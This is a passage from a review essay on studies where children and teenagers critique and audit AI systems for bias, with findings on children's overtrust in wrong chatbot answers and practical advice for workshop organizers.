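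The best evidence on ethics comes from responses to a page of results for "programmer" that showed mostly men. All four groups asked, without prompting, whether fair AI should show the world as it is or as it ought to be. Researchers disagree about this too. A high school student designed a switch that would let users choose. A 13-year-old argued that less discriminatory results could "influence how people see this job," and so change who does it. In the family workshops, however, it was usually a parent who suggested that the results came from existing habits and data.

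### Whether they need protection

Some of the examples upset the children, but they could still explain their objections. An 11-year-old Black girl wrote that the face recognition case "makes me MAD," and the suggestion about Asians and math shocked many participants, whether or not they were Asian. A 10-year-old said that some Asian people are not good at math, and an 11-year-old said the suggestion implied that no other race could be good at it.

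Solyst and colleagues reply that children already meet this kind of bias and benefit from talking about it. Most of the parents approved of the activity. The team suspects that Black parents may see such a discussion as protection, like the talk many of them have with their children about the police. This is plausible, but these parents had chosen to come, and others might object. The researchers observed the children only during the workshops, so they don't know whether any distress lasted.

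To protect the children, the researchers showed clip art for "secretary" because the photographs that came up were too explicit. Choosing the material carefully is a better response to the worry than avoiding the subject, but it is harder when participants use a live system. In the 2025 study of teenagers, a 14-year-old typed "why is my" into a search bar and was uncomfortable when it suggested "why is my wife yelling at me?"

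### From noticing a problem to proposing a remedy

To help a developer or a school, a critic has to notice that an image generator draws every chief executive as a white man, then explain why this matters and what should change. Solyst and colleagues designed a framework for teaching these skills, called Recognize, Analyze, Deliberate, and tried it with 21 middle school girls in sessions of about 90 minutes. The girls first recognized harms in the chief executive pictures during the sticky-note exercise described earlier.

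To analyze the harms, the girls learned the word "stakeholder," which none of them had heard before. It means a person or group that helped make the AI, has an interest in it or feels its effects. Each girl placed five stakeholders on a line from less to more powerful. Sixteen of the 21 put students, parents and schools toward the less powerful end, and the government and the developers toward the more powerful end. A few thought the AI itself was a stakeholder, a mistake worth correcting because it obscures who is responsible.

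To deliberate, the girls discussed four questions:

1. What would a fairer outcome be?
2. Could the powerful stakeholders share their power or work with the people harmed?
3. What could the people harmed do on their own?
4. What policies would help?

The girls' answers went well beyond asking for more diverse pictures. They suggested that developers meet students, that schools ban a harmful system, and that users organize strikes. One girl wanted companies to consult their users every month. Another thought some AI should not be used until everyone was safe. Solyst and colleagues point out that several of these ideas resemble how adults have responded to harmful algorithms. The girls may have needed the four questions to come up with these ideas, but that doesn't make the ideas any weaker.

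The survey results are less convincing. Girls who at first disagreed that they had important opinions to share about AI raised their scores by an average of one point on a five-point scale. But girls who start near the bottom have more room to rise than to fall, and anyone who happened to answer unusually low the first time would probably answer higher the second. The same effect could explain why four girls who at first agreed that AI could do harm agreed less strongly afterward. The average change for the whole group would be a fairer measure.

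### Looking for problems themselves

In these workshops, adults had already found the problems. In the 2025 auditing study, Solyst and colleagues asked 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to find problems themselves. Fifteen had some computing experience. In a two-hour session, they tried to "break" an image generator, Google Images and Google's search bar by getting results that were wrong, that they disagreed with or that could harm people. They then had a 15-minute lesson on bias and tried again for about half as long as the first time.

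Several participants used knowledge that a professional tester might not have. A 15-year-old who crocheted asked for pictures of crocheted garments and saw that the stitches weren't recognizable. Another participant knew enough about sharks to see that the generator had drawn the wrong species. Others typed in slang and references from TikTok, expecting the systems to be out of date. This is a good argument for including teenagers even when a company already has expert auditors.

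The lesson changed what the teenagers looked for. The share of prompts about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11.4 percent to 48.4 percent. These published percentages correspond to 13 of 114 prompts before the lesson and 31 of 64 after it, so the number more than doubled even though the teenagers had half as much time. Prompts that checked facts fell from 19 to 3. The lesson used examples about gender and race, and the teenagers may have followed them. Either way, an organizer who teaches only about social bias will probably hear less about false information.

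The participants then used a tool that showed the results of two prompts side by side. In one comparison, "soccer player" produced mostly men and "ballet dancer" mostly women. In a structured report, each participant rated the harm, chose emojis for their feelings, explained why the result was harmful and to whom, and suggested an improvement. The researchers agreed there was harm in 19 of the 20 reports and found the reasoning compelling in 18. They had also agreed with all 32 entries in the earlier logs where a teenager claimed to have broken the AI.

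This agreement means that, in the researchers' opinion, the teenagers raised few false alarms. It doesn't measure how many problems they missed. Finding that out would require giving them outputs with known faults and counting how many they caught.

Younger children can also write prompts that expose an AI's failures, though it is less clear that they recognize those failures. At the 2025 summer camp, Solyst and colleagues asked 11 Black girls aged 9 to 12 to break ChatGPT. Most thought at first that this was impossible. They sent 145 prompts, and the researchers judged 34 of the answers unsatisfactory. Prompts about slang and pop culture worked best. ChatGPT failed on 12 of 21, including some where it got the origin or meaning of Black cultural terms wrong, but on only 11 of 63 factual questions.

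Nine answers contained bias. One girl asked for a picture of a boy with dreads and got a white boy. Another asked for a man in a dress and got a man in a suit. But the researchers noted these faults, so the study is good evidence that the girls' knowledge can expose faults and much weaker evidence that the girls noticed them.

Both studies collected individual failures, whereas an audit should support a conclusion about the whole system. Morales-Navarro and colleagues, who are not part of Eslami's team, taught a more systematic method to 13 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Over two weeks, the teenagers built applications that sorted things into categories and wrote a sheet explaining what each was meant to do. Their peers then tested the applications, recording every input and comparing the result with their expectation. New testers took over every five minutes so that one person's ideas wouldn't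 dominate. Finally, they read all the records and wrote a report. In interviews afterward, every participant identified possible biases and drew conclusions about problems in the data or design.

### Trust in wrong answers

An earlier study by the team is the best reason to doubt that young people make reliable critics. Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, showed 26 middle school girls screenshots of ChatGPT answers, three of which were wrong. The girls called the answer correct in 59 percent of their assessments of those three, even though the researchers had already told them such systems could be biased.

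The girls often relied on how an answer looked. Seventy-three percent accepted false instructions for adding a line break to a comment, and some explained that the steps were numbered. About half accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer of 1,147,010 for 32,874 times 34,918, in some cases because it appeared to show its work. A rough check would have revealed the error, since 30,000 times 30,000 is already 900 million.

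In one of the two groups, some girls checked ChatGPT's multiplication by hand and others copied them. Only 36 percent of that group accepted ChatGPT's answer, compared with 67 percent of the other group, which had attended earlier sessions on computing. A habit of checking seems to have mattered more than familiarity with technology. The girls became more skeptical once the researchers revealed the errors, and one asked why anyone should trust ChatGPT with medical questions if it couldn't multiply. They still later suggested using generative AI to cure cancer.

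These results are consistent with the wedding example, because a girl can see who is missing from a page of pictures but has to look up research papers to find out that a list of them is wrong. No adults took the same test, so the study can't show that girls are more trusting than the people who would otherwise critique AI. But the results do mean that when a girl finds nothing wrong with an answer, an organizer should not treat this as evidence that the answer is sound.

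### Who chooses the questions

A girl can be good at criticizing AI and still have no influence over which criticisms count. Ojeda-Ramirez and colleagues write that researchers have largely neglected the question of who decides which aspects of AI deserve scrutiny. They distinguish students who supply information, which adults may use or ignore, from students who have authority over the design.

The objection applies to much of the work described here. Adults chose the eight examples in October 2023 and the five stakeholders in the framework study. Solyst and colleagues acknowledge that their wording probably led girls to propose that developers hand power down to users. A participant who thinks that AI's main problem is its water use, or that her school shouldn't buy it at all, has little chance to say so when her task is to find bias in a picture.

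Ojeda-Ramirez and colleagues tried to share the decisions more equally. Over five weekly sessions, three eleventh-grade Latinx students and three teachers in California planned lessons on generative AI. One student thought that restaurants could use a chatbot for customer service but that AI couldn't replace much else, because a restaurant is "all about the people that make it." Her teacher built the lesson on this idea. Another student proposed starting a unit with small discussions of AI's consequences, including environmental harm.

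But the researchers had introduced those consequences themselves in the sessions' opening activities. The student had more say in how to teach the questions than in which questions to ask. The study had only three students, so it shows that this arrangement is possible, not that it would work in most schools.

The open tasks in the 2025 studies are a partial answer, because the participants chose what to type. Organizers can also start from the lives of a particular group. Solyst, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *Grillz on a hijabi*, designed a learning experience for Black Muslim teenage girls, whose concerns could easily be left out of a general lesson on race or gender. Li, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?*, ran a seven-weekend program in which Black girls aged 10 to 12 created stories with AI. Several of its authors work at a local youth center, and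 Stewart, from the 2023 team, is also an author. Creating a story gives a girl more freedom than completing a worksheet about a screenshot, but the story may be harder to turn into a request that a company could carry out.

### Whether anyone acts on the criticism

Most participants in October 2023 didn't know what would happen to feedback after a user sent it. One parent said, "That's above me." A 13-year-old designed a process that would send complaints to an imagined diverse review team at Google. The teenagers in the auditing study mostly wanted their reports to go to the developers. They suggested grouping similar reports, ranking them by harm or letting the public vote on them. One teenager expected companies to ignore the reports because "they just want money."

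None of these studies reports that a company changed a product because of what a participant found, and Solyst and colleagues list contact with developers as a future step. The workshops may still be worthwhile as education. But if an organizer tells girls that they are helping to make AI fairer, and nobody outside the workshop reads their work, the girls have good reason to feel misled. In the auditing study, the team also warns that companies could exploit young people by taking useful work from them without proper compensation.

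Few workshops will have as much public pressure behind them as the British protests against the grading algorithm did, so a smaller audience is more realistic. In the workshop run by Morales-Navarro and colleagues, the reports went to the people who had built the applications and could improve them. The California students worked directly with the teachers who would use their lessons.

### What an organizer should do

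After participants have explored a system freely, they can have a short lesson and compare paired prompts. The lesson should cover false information as well as stereotypes, and teach at least one way of checking an answer, such as a rough calculation or a second source. Group work is worthwhile even though it is noisy. In the auditing study, the teenagers laughed and shared discoveries during the open activity, but when they used the tool, mostly alone, disgust was one of the most common feelings they reported.

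Organizers should test their examples shortly before the session. Chatbots have improved greatly since these studies, and ChatGPT may now correctly answer a multiplication problem it got wrong in 2023, which could lead girls to think it is always right. Children under 13 may need screenshots or an adult to type for them, since the systems in the auditing study had a minimum age of 13.

To check a finding, someone else should repeat it. The group's record should include the name of the system, the date, the exact prompt and every result, including the ones that looked fine. To test a claim about stereotypes, the group can change one word in the prompt and run both versions several times. If a generator were equally likely to draw a man or a woman each time, four pictures would all show men about 6 percent of the time, and eight would do so less than 1 percent of the time. Eight pictures that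 all show men are therefore a much better basis for a complaint than four.

Adults can help confirm that a problem is real, but they shouldn't discard a report because the harm seems minor to them. One high school student worried that younger children would report words like "crap" and flood the system with unnecessary complaints. A reviewer could group these reports separately and ask the children why the word bothered them.

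The organizer should find a recipient before the workshop and ask what that person has the power to change. A school's technology coordinator may be able to stop using a program or complain to its supplier as a paying customer, which is more than most children can do through a feedback button. Each report should state the problem, who it affects and the change the participants want, but leave out the participants' names and other personal details. The recipient should agree to answer by a certain date, and the organizer should share the answer with the participants, even if it is a refusal.
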